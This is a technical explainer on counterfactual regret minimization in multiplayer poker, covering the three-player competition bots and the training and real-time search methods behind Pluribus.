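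The same can happen in a three-player zero-sum game, such as the voting game from the previous section, in which the two players in the majority earn 1/2 each and the odd one out loses 1. Suppose players 1 and 2 always make the same choice, 0 half the time and 1 half the time, while player 3 chooses at random. Player 3 loses 1/2 on average and the other two earn 1/4 each. Player 3 wouldn't gain by committing to one choice, and player 1 or player 2 would average only 0 by doing so, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 are in effect a team, although they haven't agreed to be one. If all three instead play their marginal strategies independently, everyone averages 0, and player 1 no longer earns the 1/4 it earned in training.

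In poker, the averaged strategies can still come close to an equilibrium, as Abou Risk and Szafron (2010) found for three-player Kuhn poker in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*.

### Eliminating dominated play

Gibson found guarantees that still hold, based on the idea of domination. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the opponents do. In the table above, B strictly dominates C. A strategy is iteratively strictly dominated if it becomes strictly dominated after the players rule out other dominated strategies, one after another. Gibson also applies the idea to single actions. An action at a decision is strictly dominated if some strategy earns more from that decision onward than any strategy that takes the action, against all opponents who allow play to reach the decision.

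He proves three results for games in which every player learns by minimizing regret:

- In a one-shot game with regret matching, take any iteratively strictly dominated strategy. After a finite number of passes, the current strategy always gives zero probability to at least one of the actions that the dominated strategy uses. If the dominated strategy is a single action, the player never chooses it again.
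- In CFR, the regret total of an iteratively strictly dominated action becomes negative after a finite number of passes and stays negative. This requires the opponents to keep reaching the information sets involved, with at least some fixed probability on at least some fixed share of passes. If it also becomes rare for any information set to have no positive regret, the action's share of both the passes and the average strategy shrinks to zero.
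- In CFR, if it becomes rare for any information set to have no positive regret, the current strategy gives positive probability to everything in an iteratively strictly dominated strategy on only a vanishing share of passes.

In the payoff table above, C earns exactly 1 less than B on every pass, so after T passes its total regret is T lower than B's. The usual bound for regret matching with three actions and payoffs from −1 to 2 limits B's total to 3√(3T). C's total is therefore at most 3√(3T) − T, which is negative for every T above 27, and from then on regret matching gives C zero probability. This requires that when no total is positive, the program chooses among the actions with the highest total rather than uniformly at random. Once all the dominated actions of this kind are eliminated, other actions may be dominated in the remaining game, and the same argument eliminates them in turn.

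In two-player Kuhn poker, avoiding dominated actions is nearly enough to play well. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, and either may bet one more chip. Calling a bet with the jack and folding the king are strictly dominated, because the jack always loses and the king always wins. If the second player makes neither mistake, betting a queen becomes a mistake for the first player, since only a king will call. Gibson ran a tournament of six strategies, including one that avoids these three actions and otherwise plays at random. It broke even with each of the three equilibrium strategies and had the highest total winnings, at 0.043 chips per hand compared with their 0.033 to 0.036. A strategy that avoided only the first two mistakes lost to all three equilibrium strategies.

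Gibson's theorems give much weaker assurance in Texas hold'em. Few actions are bad against every possible opponent, and Gibson notes that the game is too complex to identify dominated play beyond obvious errors such as folding the best hand. He leaves open how much the theorems explain CFR's success there. The theorems also apply only within the abstraction, and many of the best bots use abstractions that discard earlier information, which violates an assumption of the proofs.

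A strategy can also be dangerous without being strictly dominated. In Offense-Defense, the three-player game in which player 0 can relax or defend, relaxing never earns more than defending and can lose 2. But the two choices earn the same when nobody attacks player 0, so relaxing is not strictly dominated and the theorems do not rule it out.

They also do not rule out an average strategy that is strictly dominated. Gibson demonstrates this with a small game, and the same effect occurs with the following payoffs. Suppose the row player earns 2 when A meets a or B meets b, −2 when A meets b or B meets a, and 1 from C in every case. The column player wants to match A with a and B with b. If self-play alternates between (A, a) and (B, b), the row player earns 2 on every iteration and has no regret. The row player's average strategy is an even mixture of A and B, which earns 0 against any opponent,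 so it is strictly dominated by C, which always earns 1.

### The first three-player bots

Researchers entered CFR bots in multiplayer competitions before any of this theory existed. The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006 and added a six-player limit hold'em event in 2008. The University of Alberta's Poki won it against five other entries. Poki dated from 1999, so Abou Risk (2009), in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create a Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agent*, took its win as evidence of little or no progress in multiplayer poker. In 2009 the event changed to three players to encourage research.

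Even three-player limit hold'em has about 10²⁴ game states, a million times as many as the heads-up game. Abou Risk and Szafron therefore used very coarse abstractions. Their bot PR2 sorted hands into only two groups in each betting round, above average and below average, but kept track of the groups from earlier rounds. A second bot, IR16, used sixteen groups per round and did not retain the earlier ones. The longer of two IR16 runs took about a month and made 43 million passes.

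The two researchers tested these bots against Poki and three simple programs that ignore their cards, with 1.2 million hands for each combination of three players. IR16 made a profit at every table except the one with Always-Raise, which raises whenever it can, and Probe, which chooses between calling and raising at random. There the two versions of IR16 lost 636 and 725 mbb/game, though a player who folds every hand in a three-player game loses only 500. PR2 won 734 mbb/game at the same table, so the loss was avoidable. Nobody designed Always-Raise or Probe to exploit IR16, but their play was very different from the play it was trained against.

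No such programs appeared in the 2009 competition, which had seven entries from five teams. IR16 finished first in both three-player events, one scored by total winnings and the other by repeatedly eliminating the weakest program. It won 319 mbb/game on average, and between 217 and 442 against each of the nine pairs of opponents from other teams. Margins that large are due as much to weak opponents as to IR16's strength.

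The competition also did not show how much an opponent designed to beat IR16 could win. Abou Risk and Szafron judged it infeasible to compute a best response even within the abstraction, and pointed out that a best response would not show how the bot does against two arbitrary opponents. No humans played in the competition. Abou Risk suggested matches against humans as future work, with the two human players in separate rooms and under anonymous names so that they could not collude against the bot.

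### Joining separately computed strategies

In about 70% of the hands that IR16 played against itself, one player folded before the flop. The rest of the hand is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the guarantees of CFR apply again. This game is also small enough for a finer abstraction. Abou Risk and Szafron computed separate "heads-up experts" for the six most common ways of reaching this point, and their bot switched to these experts when those situations arose.

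An expert's strategy is only as good as its assumptions about the hands that the players hold after the earlier betting. PR2's average result in a tournament improved from −47 to −21 mbb/game with experts that assumed random hands, and to 8 with experts that assumed ranges of hands based on poker knowledge. IR16's average fell from 57 to 26 with random hands and to 49 with the knowledge-based ranges. The version of IR16 with knowledge-based experts still came second in both 2009 events.

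Gibson and Szafron studied this trade-off more generally in *On Strategy Stitching in Large Extensive Form Multiplayer Games*. A *static expert* is computed separately for its part of the game, with play elsewhere following a precomputed base strategy. This frees memory for a very fine abstraction, but the base strategy is computed without accounting for how the expert will play. A *dynamic expert* learns at the same time as the base strategy, so the two fit together but must share the available memory.

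Under the same memory limit in three-player hold'em, static experts that fixed everyone's earlier play won 3.1 mbb/game, while dynamic experts lost 4.9 and the base strategy alone lost 6.1. The static experts used up to 194,481 groups of hands on the river, compared with 7,290 for the dynamic experts.

In two-player Leduc hold'em, where Gibson and Szafron could compute exploitability, fixing the opponent's earlier play made static experts much more exploitable but barely changed their winnings. Static experts that fixed it earned 29.2 thousandths of an ante per hand and had an exploitability of 433. Those that fixed only the bot's own earlier play earned 28.9 and had an exploitability of 168.

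### The later champions

The static experts bot won both three-player events in 2010. Gibson later played it against the 2009, 2011 and 2012 winners of the elimination event. The table shows how many groups of hands each bot distinguished on the river and its average result against pairs of the others.

| Winner | River groups in most of the game | River groups in selected parts | Result (mbb/game) |
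|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (IR16) | 16 | none | −26 ± 4 |
| 2010 | 25 | 26,160 | −10 ± 4 |
| 2011 | 500 | 78,480 | 11 ± 4 |
| 2012 | 50 | 840,000 | 24 ± 4 |

Each winner did better than the one before. Finer abstractions probably account for much of the improvement, but the bots also differed in how they grouped similar hands and how long they trained.

For the 2012 bot, Gibson chose the selected parts differently. He scored each betting sequence by multiplying how often the bot had faced it in the previous year's matches by the size of the pot. Only 0.023% of betting sequences scored high enough for the fine abstraction, including some with all three players still in the hand. CFR computed all parts of the strategy together in 16 days on 48 processors. In the 2012 total-winnings event, the bot won 28 ± 5 mbb/game, while the other three programs lost between 4 and 12 mbb/game. The bot's margin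 was less than a tenth of IR16's in 2009, though against different opponents. Alberta's bots won six of the seven three-player events they entered from 2010 to 2013, according to Gibson's *Regret Minimization in Games* (2014).

All the winners from 2009 to 2012 played the average strategy. With three players, no convergence theorem gives a reason to prefer the average, so Gibson tried playing the final current strategy instead. This halves the memory needed, because the program no longer stores the running average. When he recomputed the 2012 bot, the average strategy took 20 days to reach a win rate of 25 mbb/game against the earlier winners, while the current strategy exceeded that rate after 5 days. Gibson could not say whether the current strategy did better because it removed dominated play faster.

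All these bots played a fixed strategy and did not adapt to their opponents. Gibson and Szafron, in *Regret Minimization in Multiplayer Extensive Games*, considered opponent modelling essential for building a world-class player of multiplayer limit hold'em. Pluribus later beat professionals at multiplayer no-limit hold'em without it.

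## Computing a strategy for the whole six-player game before play

Pluribus learned its blueprint, a coarse strategy for the whole game, through self-play that began with random actions. It used CFR, the method that also produced the three-player champions, but those bots played limit hold'em. Six players and free choice of bet sizes make the game much larger, so Brown and Sandholm had to simplify it and speed up the learning. Most of these steps could leave a weakness that an opponent in the full game might find.

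### Shrinking the game

CFR stores numbers for every information set. Gibson estimated that even three-player limit hold'em would take hundreds of petabytes of memory. Pluribus's game adds three more players and allows any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000. Brown and Sandholm shrank the game by limiting the raises players could make in training and by merging similar hands.

At each decision, the blueprint allows between 1 and 14 raise sizes, as well as folding and calling when legal. Brown and Sandholm chose the sizes by hand, guided by those that earlier versions of Pluribus had used with significant probability. The blueprint allows the most sizes before the flop, where the finished bot usually follows it directly, and fewer on the flop. On the turn and river, the first raise can be half the pot, the whole pot or all the player's remaining chips, and later raises can only be the whole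 pot or all remaining chips.

These limits still leave 664,845,654 possible betting sequences. They also mean that an opponent can bet an amount that never came up in training, and Pluribus then has to round it to a familiar size or compute a new reply. Self-play also cannot show that a missing raise size would have earned more, so if the earlier versions wrongly neglected a size, their successor could not correct the mistake.

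Before the flop, a player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, but many differ only in their suits, which leaves 169 distinct hands. The blueprint treats each of these separately. On each later round, it sorts all combinations of private and community cards into 200 groups and plays every hand in a group the same way.

| Round | Strategically distinct situations | Groups in the blueprint | Average situations per group |
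|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop | 169 | 169 | 1 |
| Flop | 1,286,792 | 200 | 6,434 |
| Turn | 55,190,538 | 200 | about 276,000 |
| River | 2,428,287,420 | 200 | about 12.1 million |

A clustering algorithm formed the groups by comparing features chosen for poker. It might, for example, group a nine-high straight with a ten-high straight. The resulting abstraction is far coarser than the one the 2012 three-player champion used in the most important parts of the game.

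Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that grouping may hide subtle differences that matter for superhuman play, so during a match Pluribus never uses groups for the current betting round. The groups can still affect its preflop play. Whether a hand is worth calling with before the flop depends on how the later rounds go, and in training all six players played those rounds using 200 groups per round.

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that a finer abstraction does not always move a strategy closer to equilibrium, even with two players. They solved several abstractions of Leduc hold'em, the toy game with six cards, and computed how exploitable the first player's strategy was in the full game. The figures below are in thousandths of a small bet per hand. The coarse view merges jacks with queens.

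| First player's view in training | Second player's view in training | First player's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 0 |
| Coarse | Full | 69.0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 272.2 |
| Full | Coarse | 348.9 |

Between the last two rows, the first player gains information but becomes more exploitable, because the solver finds the best play against an opponent who cannot tell a jack from a queen, while a real opponent can. Waugh and colleagues proved that refining a player's own abstraction does not make the player more exploitable if the opponent's side is left unabstracted in training, but that is rarely feasible in a large game. In practice, finer abstractions have usually produced stronger poker bots, including in the three-player competitions. But nobody can infer from the number of groups how much an opponent could win from Pluribus.

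### Sampling instead of searching every branch

Ordinary CFR goes through the whole game tree on every pass, which would take too long even in the smaller game. Monte Carlo CFR visits only a random part of the tree on each pass. Pluribus uses a form called external sampling, which explores every action one player could take but samples the other players' actions and the cards dealt. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) introduced this method.

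The pseudocode that Brown and Sandholm published takes the six players in turn. For the player whose strategy it is updating, the program does the following:

1. Whenever the game calls for cards, deal them at random.
2. When another player has to act, draw one action from that player's current strategy and continue with it.
3. When the updating player has to act, work out the current strategy by regret matching. Then try every available action, following each one to the end of the hand by these same steps.
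4. Average the values of those actions, using the current strategy's probabilities.
5. Add to each action's regret total the difference between its value and that average.

The CFR procedure for two players multiplied each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent would lead to that decision. External sampling skips this step. If the cards and the other players lead to a decision once in a hundred hands, the program updates it about once in a hundred passes, which has the same effect on average.

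Individual updates are noisy. Suppose a player's raise wins 2 big blinds when everyone folds, which happens three times in four, and loses 10 when someone calls. A full pass would calculate the raise's exact value, 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 10 = −1. A sampled pass gives either 2 or −10, and the average approaches −1 over many passes.

In return, each pass takes much less computation. Lanctot and colleagues analysed only two-player zero-sum games. They found that if both players make about the same number of decisions, the work per pass grows with the square root of the number of game states, rather than in proportion to that number. In a one-card poker game with a 500-card deck, a full pass took 28 seconds and a sampled pass took 99 microseconds. For their bound on average regret to hold with probability 1 − p, it must be multiplied by 1 + √(2/p), which is about 7.3 for 95% confidence (p = 0.05),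 regardless of the game's size. With six players, the reduction in work per pass should be even greater, because each player makes only about a sixth of the decisions.

More training reduces the noise, but it doesn't guarantee that the program reaches every part of the game. Pluribus reached 413,507,309 of its betting sequences in training, or 62%, and missed the other 251 million. The updating player usually tries every action, so most of the missing sequences must depend on choices that the *other* players almost never made. A human opponent can make those choices. Training has produced no regrets for the situations that follow, so regret matching chooses uniformly at random. Pluribus reduces this problem by computing a fresh strategy during play after the flop, but those computations still use the blueprint to estimate what happens later.

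### Giving early passes less weight

The first pass consists of random play, which is usually terrible, but its regrets remain in the totals. In ordinary CFR, each of T passes has a weight of 1/T. Linear CFR, which Brown and Sandholm (2018) introduced in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, multiplies the regrets from pass t by t. The weights then add up to 1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2, so the first pass has a share of

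2 / (T(T + 1)).

After 1,000 passes, that is 1/500,500, compared with 1/1,000 in ordinary CFR.

In an example from the same paper, a player repeatedly chooses among three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. Random play on the first pass earns about −333,333 on average, so the first two actions get regrets of 333,333 and 333,334, although the second is better. Each later pass changes these totals by at most 1. Ordinary CFR and its faster variant CFR+ take 471,407 passes to always choose the better action, while Linear CFR takes 970. Linear CFR weights each pass by its number, and the numbers from 1 to 970 add up to about 471,000, so its 970 passes correct the totals about as much as 471,000 equally weighted ones.

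Pluribus applied the idea only during the first 400 minutes of the run, multiplying all regret totals by a fraction every ten minutes: 1/2 after ten minutes, 2/3 after twenty, 3/4 after thirty and so on. Together, these fractions shrank the regrets from the first ten minutes to about one fortieth of their original size. Brown and Sandholm judged that further multiplications would take more time than they saved.

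Brown and Sandholm suspect that linear weighting made training about three times as fast. The evidence comes from their 2018 experiments on two-player games, which used four endgames from heads-up no-limit hold'em and a small bidding game called Goofspiel. Linear CFR did especially well when the pot was small compared with the players' remaining chips, so that a bad action could lose a lot of chips. It did poorly in Goofspiel, which probably has no actions that bad, and over very long runs it seemed to fall behind CFR+. But the changes that make CFR+ fast don't help when the program samples the game tree, while linear weighting improved the sampled version in both endgames where they tried it.

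This shortcut seems the least likely of them all to create a weakness, because it raises the worst-case bound on regret by a factor of only 2/√3, or about 1.15.

### Skipping very bad actions

After 200 minutes, the program skipped the updating player's hopeless actions on 95% of passes and explored all of that player's actions on the other 5%. An action counted as hopeless if its regret total was below −300,000,000. If regrets are in dollars, that is like losing a full $10,000 stack 30,000 more times than the current strategy would have.

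The program never skipped actions on the river. It also never skipped actions that ended the hand at once, because checking them takes almost no computation. Brown and Sandholm stopped regret totals from falling below −310,000,000, so that an action that started to do well would soon rise above the threshold and return to normal exploration. They estimated that these refinements roughly doubled the speed.

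Skipping also improves the strategy that each group of hands shares. On the flop, an average group contains 6,434 situations, including some that start with hands a good player would have folded. Suppose 1,000 situations in one group come from playable hands and 5,434 from hands that should have been folded. If the program visits all of them equally often, the playable hands supply 16% of the updates. If it visits the situations from the other hands 5% as often, they count as about 272 situations, and the playable hands supply 79%. The group's strategy then fits the hands the bot will actually hold, as if the abstraction were finer. This benefit disappears on the river, because no later rounds remain in which hands could share a strategy.

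The effect is stronger with six players than with two. Good players at a full table fold most hands early, so strong play reaches an even smaller fraction of the game tree and the program can skip more of it.

The program can misjudge an action and then seldom check it again. An action may do badly against the other players' strategies at one stage of training and become profitable once those strategies change. Its stored total will eventually reflect the change, but the program examines the action on only one pass in twenty, and any later situations that depend on it get little training in the meantime. The floor of −310,000,000 lets the total recover sooner, but it also means that the stored totals no longer equal the true regrets that the theorems describe.

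### Averaging without a theorem

With six players, no theorem shows that the average strategy is better than the current one. Brown and Sandholm used averages anyway, and computed them differently for different parts of the game.

For the preflop round, the program started keeping a running average after the first 800 minutes. Once every 10,000 passes, it drew an action from each player's current strategy at the preflop decisions it reached, and added 1 to a counter for that action. The final probabilities are proportional to the counters. For the later rounds, the program saved a copy of the current strategy to disk every 200 minutes, and Brown and Sandholm averaged the copies afterwards. An eight-day run has time for just over fifty copies. Saving copies cut memory use by nearly half, because a running average would have needed a second number beside every regret, and it also reduced the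 computation in each pass.

Leaving out the first 800 minutes of training keeps the crudest play out of the blueprint. Early in training, for example, Pluribus tried limping, or entering the pot by just calling the big blind. It gradually stopped limping, which most professionals also avoid, except in the small blind, where a player has already put in half the amount needed to call.

Averaging across fifty copies also evens out the random swings of a sampled strategy. But it may not have been the best choice, since Gibson reached strong three-player play sooner without averaging. Dropping the average also saved memory, which he used for an abstraction twice as large. The current strategy from that abstraction eventually did better than both the average and the current strategy from the smaller one. Brown and Sandholm report no such comparison for six players.

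An average can also be weaker than the strategies that went into it, because it can pair choices that the players didn't learn together, as in the coordination games of the previous section. One player might raise aggressively, as it did in some copies, while another plays cautiously, as it did in others, even if the two styles never met in self-play. Nobody has measured how much this weakens Pluribus.

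### What the training cost

Brown and Sandholm computed the blueprint in 8 days on a single 64-core server, using 12,400 core hours, less than 512 GB of memory and no graphics processors. They estimated the cost at about $144, based on 2019 cloud rates for spare capacity. That figure covers only the final blueprint, not the earlier versions that helped determine its raise sizes. Cepheus needed far more computation for the much smaller game of heads-up limit, but its computation produced a proven upper bound on exploitability, which the Pluribus blueprint lacks.

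A rough calculation shows why memory mattered. Storing one regret for each combination of a betting sequence met in training and one of 200 groups takes about 83 billion numbers. Brown and Sandholm used 4 bytes for each number, or about 331 GB in total. The more usual 8 bytes would have taken 662 GB, and keeping a running average for every round would have added a similar amount.

The training server had 3 TB of memory and could have held a finer blueprint, but Brown and Sandholm wanted a compressed blueprint to fit on a machine with 128 GB for live play. They expected that more memory and computation would have made the bot stronger. They did not measure how much each technique contributed, because matches against people are expensive and luck heavily affects the results. The estimated speedups therefore apply to training time and do not show how much the shortcuts changed the quality of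 the finished strategy.

### Later training methods with three or more players

Neural networks could remove the need to sort hands into groups. In Deep CFR, a network learns to predict regrets from sampled hands and generalizes to similar situations. But *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) describes both Deep CFR and its own simpler version only for two-player zero-sum games.

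*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports neural self-play in a three-player version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker with on the order of 10¹⁷ states. It uses R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash, a program for the two-player board game Stratego. R-NaD steadies learning by subtracting a penalty from a player's payoff when their strategy departs from a reference strategy, and crediting the penalty to the opponent. With three players, crediting the full penalty to both opponents would stop the payoffs from summing to zero. One of the two versions in the paper therefore gives each opponent half, so a penalty of 0.6 adds 0.3 to each opponent's payoff. With N players, each opponent's share is 1/(N − 1).

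The paper gives memory and computing time as its reasons for preferring R-NaD to CFR, and argues that even sampled CFR requires exhaustive traversals. External sampling exhaustively traverses only one player's actions, but their number still grows quickly in a game with many rounds of bidding. A network avoids a table of hundreds of billions of bytes, but it may carry an error from one situation to others that only look similar. It also doesn't restore the missing guarantee. *SpinGPT* (2025), which applies a language model to poker, concludes that as of September 2025 newer approaches to multiplayer play had not outperformed CFR.

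## Searching for a better strategy during play

Before the flop, Pluribus mostly plays its blueprint. On every later betting round, it computes a new, finer strategy for the current situation, taking between 1 and 33 seconds per search. Chess programs also search during play, but their method fails when players have private information. The methods that replace it have guarantees only for two-player zero-sum games, and the version Pluribus uses lacks those guarantees even in such games.

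### Why chess-style lookahead fails

A chess program looks some number of moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best one. Brown and Sandholm show how this fails in a form of rock-paper-scissors where player 1 chooses first but keeps the choice hidden until player 2 has chosen. Suppose player 1 looks one move ahead and assumes that player 2 will reply with the equilibrium strategy of playing each option a third of the time. Rock, Paper and Scissors then all have an estimated value of 0, so player 1 may always play Rock. But if player 2 switches to always playing Paper, Rock is worth −1.

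The zeros are correct equilibrium values, so a more accurate evaluation wouldn't help. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a variant in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 whenever either player chooses Scissors. The equilibrium is now to play Rock and Paper 40% of the time each and Scissors 20%, but every action is still worth 0 against it, so a search can't work out those percentages from the values alone. The value of a position depends on the searcher's own strategy. The more often player 1 chooses Rock, the more player 2 gains by answering with Paper, and the less Rock is worth.

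Two earlier heads-up bots dealt with this in ways that require too much computation with six players. Libratus searched only when it could continue to the end of the hand. DeepStack's neural network estimated values from both players' beliefs about each other's cards. It had more than 2,000 inputs, and training it took over a million core hours.

### Continuation strategies

Pluribus stops its search at a depth limit and adds one more decision there. Each player still in the hand chooses one of four strategies to follow for the rest of it. One is the blueprint. The others multiply the blueprint's probability of folding, calling or raising by 5 and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For an invented decision, the four look like this:

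| Continuation | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tilted toward folding | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Tilted toward calling | 1/12 | 5/6 | 1/12 |
| Tilted toward raising | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 |

CFR handles this choice like any other action, so players can mix the four continuations. They choose simultaneously, and a player's choice can depend on their own cards but not on anyone else's. In rock-paper-scissors, player 2 would similarly choose between continuing with always Rock, always Paper or always Scissors. If player 1 always played Rock, player 2 could win by choosing always Paper, so the search would settle on player 1 playing each move a third of the time.

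A short list of continuations covers many opponent strategies because players choose from it separately at each information set. With ten continuations and 100 information sets at the depth limit, an opponent has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. The tilted versions are also plausible ways to play. At an equilibrium, all the actions that a player mixes have the same expected winnings, so one player could tilt toward any of them without lowering their expected winnings if the others didn't change their strategies.

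Brown and colleagues prove that, in two-player zero-sum games, a search of this kind can find part of an equilibrium strategy. The proof assumes that the program has followed an equilibrium up to that point and has the equilibrium's expected results beyond the depth limit against every deterministic strategy the opponent could use. A search that starts partway through the game also requires the most that the opponent could have expected in each starting situation. Pluribus has a rough blueprint instead of an equilibrium, four continuations instead of all of them, and up to five opponents. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) notes that the method works in practice beyond two-player zero-sum games, but the proof does not cover other games.

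The 2018 paper's experiments are also heads-up. Its bot, Modicum, played two former competition winners, Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot. The results are in mbb/game, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Modicum's strategy | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one continuation | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuations | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

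Most of the gain against Baby Tartanian8 comes from searching at all. The extra continuations probably matter more against an opponent that adapts, which neither of these programs did. In a smaller game where Brown and colleagues could compute exploitability, they tested replies to a bet size missing from the blueprint. Searching with one continuation was more exploitable than rounding the bet to a size in the blueprint, while searching with 16 was almost as good as having trained on the bet.

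In Modicum, only the opponent could choose a continuation, while the searcher had to follow the blueprint. This gave the opponent an advantage that made the bot too cautious. Pluribus lets the searcher choose as well. Brown and Sandholm say this is still sound in theory for two-player zero-sum games. They call depth-limited search the most important improvement behind six-player play and estimate that it cut computation and memory by a factor of at least 100,000.

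An opponent could profit by playing in a way that the four continuations don't cover, because the search can't detect a weakness against such play. Each tilt applies to the whole rest of the hand, so no mixture of them describes a player who calls too often on the turn and then raises too often on the river. A tilt also can't introduce an action that the blueprint never takes, because multiplying a probability of zero by five leaves it at zero.

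### Beliefs about every player's cards

A search with hidden cards cannot start from one known position. Pluribus instead assigns a probability to each of the 1,326 pairs of private cards that a player could hold. It does this for all players, including itself, from the viewpoint of an observer who sees only the betting and the community cards. Each pair starts at 1/1,326. At the end of a betting round, Pluribus updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

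new probability of a pair = (old probability × chance of the observed actions with that pair) / (the sum of the same product over all pairs).

Suppose a player raises before the flop. Under the strategy that Pluribus attributes to that player, they would raise with all strong hands, 40% of medium hands and 6% of weak hands. These three kinds of hand are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Hands | Pairs | Share before the raise | Chance of raising | Pairs × chance | Share after the raise |
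|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 126 | 9.5% | 100% | 126 | 42% |
| Medium | 300 | 22.6% | 40% | 120 | 40% |
| Weak | 900 | 67.9% | 6% | 54 | 18% |

The products sum to 300, so each strong pair now has probability 1/300 and each weak pair 0.06/300, or 1/5,000.

Pluribus cannot observe its opponents' strategies, so it computes how it would have played in their position and assumes that they did the same. If the player in the example really raises with 30% of weak hands, the last product is 270 instead of 54, and weak hands make up 52% of the raises. Pluribus would still estimate their share at 18%. It would then tend to overestimate how often this player has strong cards and fold too often to later bets. Against someone who never raises with weak hands, it would overestimate how often they have weak cards and call too often.

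Pluribus tracks the probability of each hand it could have, because its opponents can infer from its betting which cards it is likely to hold. It first computes a strategy for every possible hand, balancing strong hands against bluffs, and then picks an action for its actual hand.

### The search procedure

From the flop onward, the pseudocode by Brown and Sandholm amounts to these steps:

1. At the start of a betting round, update the beliefs using the most recently computed strategy, or the blueprint if there has been no search yet. The start of the round becomes the starting point of the search.
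2. Build a small model of the play that could follow, with between one and six raise sizes at each decision and between 100 and 2,000 betting sequences in all. Treat all hands separately in the current round, and sort hands on later rounds into 500 groups.
3. Solve the model with a linearly weighted form of CFR.
4. When it is Pluribus's turn, draw an action using the probabilities for the hand it actually holds. Hold those probabilities fixed in any later search during the same round.
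5. If an opponent makes a bet that the model doesn't include, add the bet and solve the model again from the start of the round. Otherwise, keep using the current strategy.

How far the search looks ahead depends on the round and the number of players.

| Round | Players in the hand | Depth limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preflop, when Pluribus searches at all | Up to four | End of the preflop round |
| Flop | More than two at the start of the round | Start of the turn or just after the second raise, whichever comes first |
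| Flop | Two at the start of the round | End of the hand |
| Turn and river | Any number | End of the hand |

The continuation strategies therefore matter only before the flop and on flops with three or more players. Otherwise, the search reaches the end of the hand, as in Libratus, though it uses coarse groups for later rounds.

Earlier programs that repeated their search within a hand usually started from the latest decision, which treats everything before it as settled. Pluribus goes back to the start of the round, so it allows for opponents who changed strategy at any point in that round. Only its beliefs from earlier rounds depend on its assumption about how opponents play.

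When Pluribus searches again, it keeps the probabilities of its own past actions fixed for the hand it holds. Without this, the new strategy could conflict with what Pluribus has already done. Suppose actions A and B lead to identical results. The first search might always choose A, so Pluribus plays A, but a second search after an unexpected bet might always choose B. The second strategy would then never reach the current situation, and its choices there could be nonsense.

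The probabilities for Pluribus's other possible hands can still change. A second search may therefore model Pluribus as having bluffed earlier in the round with hands it would actually have folded. An opponent who knew how Pluribus plays those hands could then judge its bluffs better than the search accounts for.

### Safe and unsafe search

A search is *unsafe* if it assumes that the opponents followed a particular strategy before the search began. In a two-player zero-sum game, a *safe* search guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains the difference with a game called Coin Toss.

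Player 1 sees whether a fair coin has landed heads or tails, then either sells it or plays. Selling is worth $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails. If player 1 plays, player 2 guesses the side. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong or if player 2 forfeits. Player 2's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time. Playing then earns player 1 the same as selling, whichever side the coin landed on, for an average of $0.

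Suppose that in a poor blueprint, player 1 plays 3/4 of the time with heads and 1/2 of the time with tails, while player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. When player 1 plays, Bayes' rule puts the chance of heads at (3/4)/(3/4 + 1/2) = 3/5. An unsafe search uses this probability and always guesses heads. Player 1 can respond by selling whenever the coin is heads, for $0.50, and playing whenever it is tails, for $1, which averages $0.75. Player 1 could average at most $0.50 against the original blueprint, so the search has made player 2 more exploitable.

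A safe search limits what the opponent can earn with each private holding. Against the blueprint, player 1 earns at most 0 by playing with heads and $0.50 by playing with tails, so a new strategy for player 2 must not let player 1 earn more in either case. Always guessing heads would let player 1 earn $1 with tails, so it is unsafe. The Maxmargin method pushes player 1's earnings as far below both limits as it can, by guessing heads 5/8 of the time and tails 3/8. Player 1's best average is then $0.375, which is lower than against the blueprint but still above the optimal 0, because the method doesn't account for what player 1 could earn by selling.

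The same paper measures the exploitability of both kinds of search in a two-player version of hold'em that ends after the flop. It reports results in mbb/game for blueprints that sort flop situations into different numbers of groups.

| Groups on the flop | Blueprint | Unsafe search | Safe search (Maxmargin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 134.7 |
| 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.2 | 77.9 |
| 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 19.5 |

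Unsafe search worked best with the two coarser blueprints, but with the finest one it made the bot almost ten times as exploitable. Ganzfried and Sandholm found in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* that unsafe search can do very badly in some games while guaranteeing low exploitability in others.

Brown and Sandholm chose unsafe search for Pluribus because careful versions of it tend to beat safe search in head-to-head matches. It is also about four times as fast, since it can skip hands that a player would already have folded, which are most hands at a six-player table. They expected the danger to be limited because their searches start just after new community cards appear, where unsafe search had usually produced strategies with low exploitability in two-player tests. But the search that reached an exploitability of 396.8 mbb/game also started right after the flop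 cards, which weakens this argument. The Pluribus blueprint does use 200 groups, though, and unsafe search did well at that level of detail.

Safe search would not have guaranteed a limit on Pluribus's losses, because limiting what one opponent can win does not limit what the bot can lose to the others.

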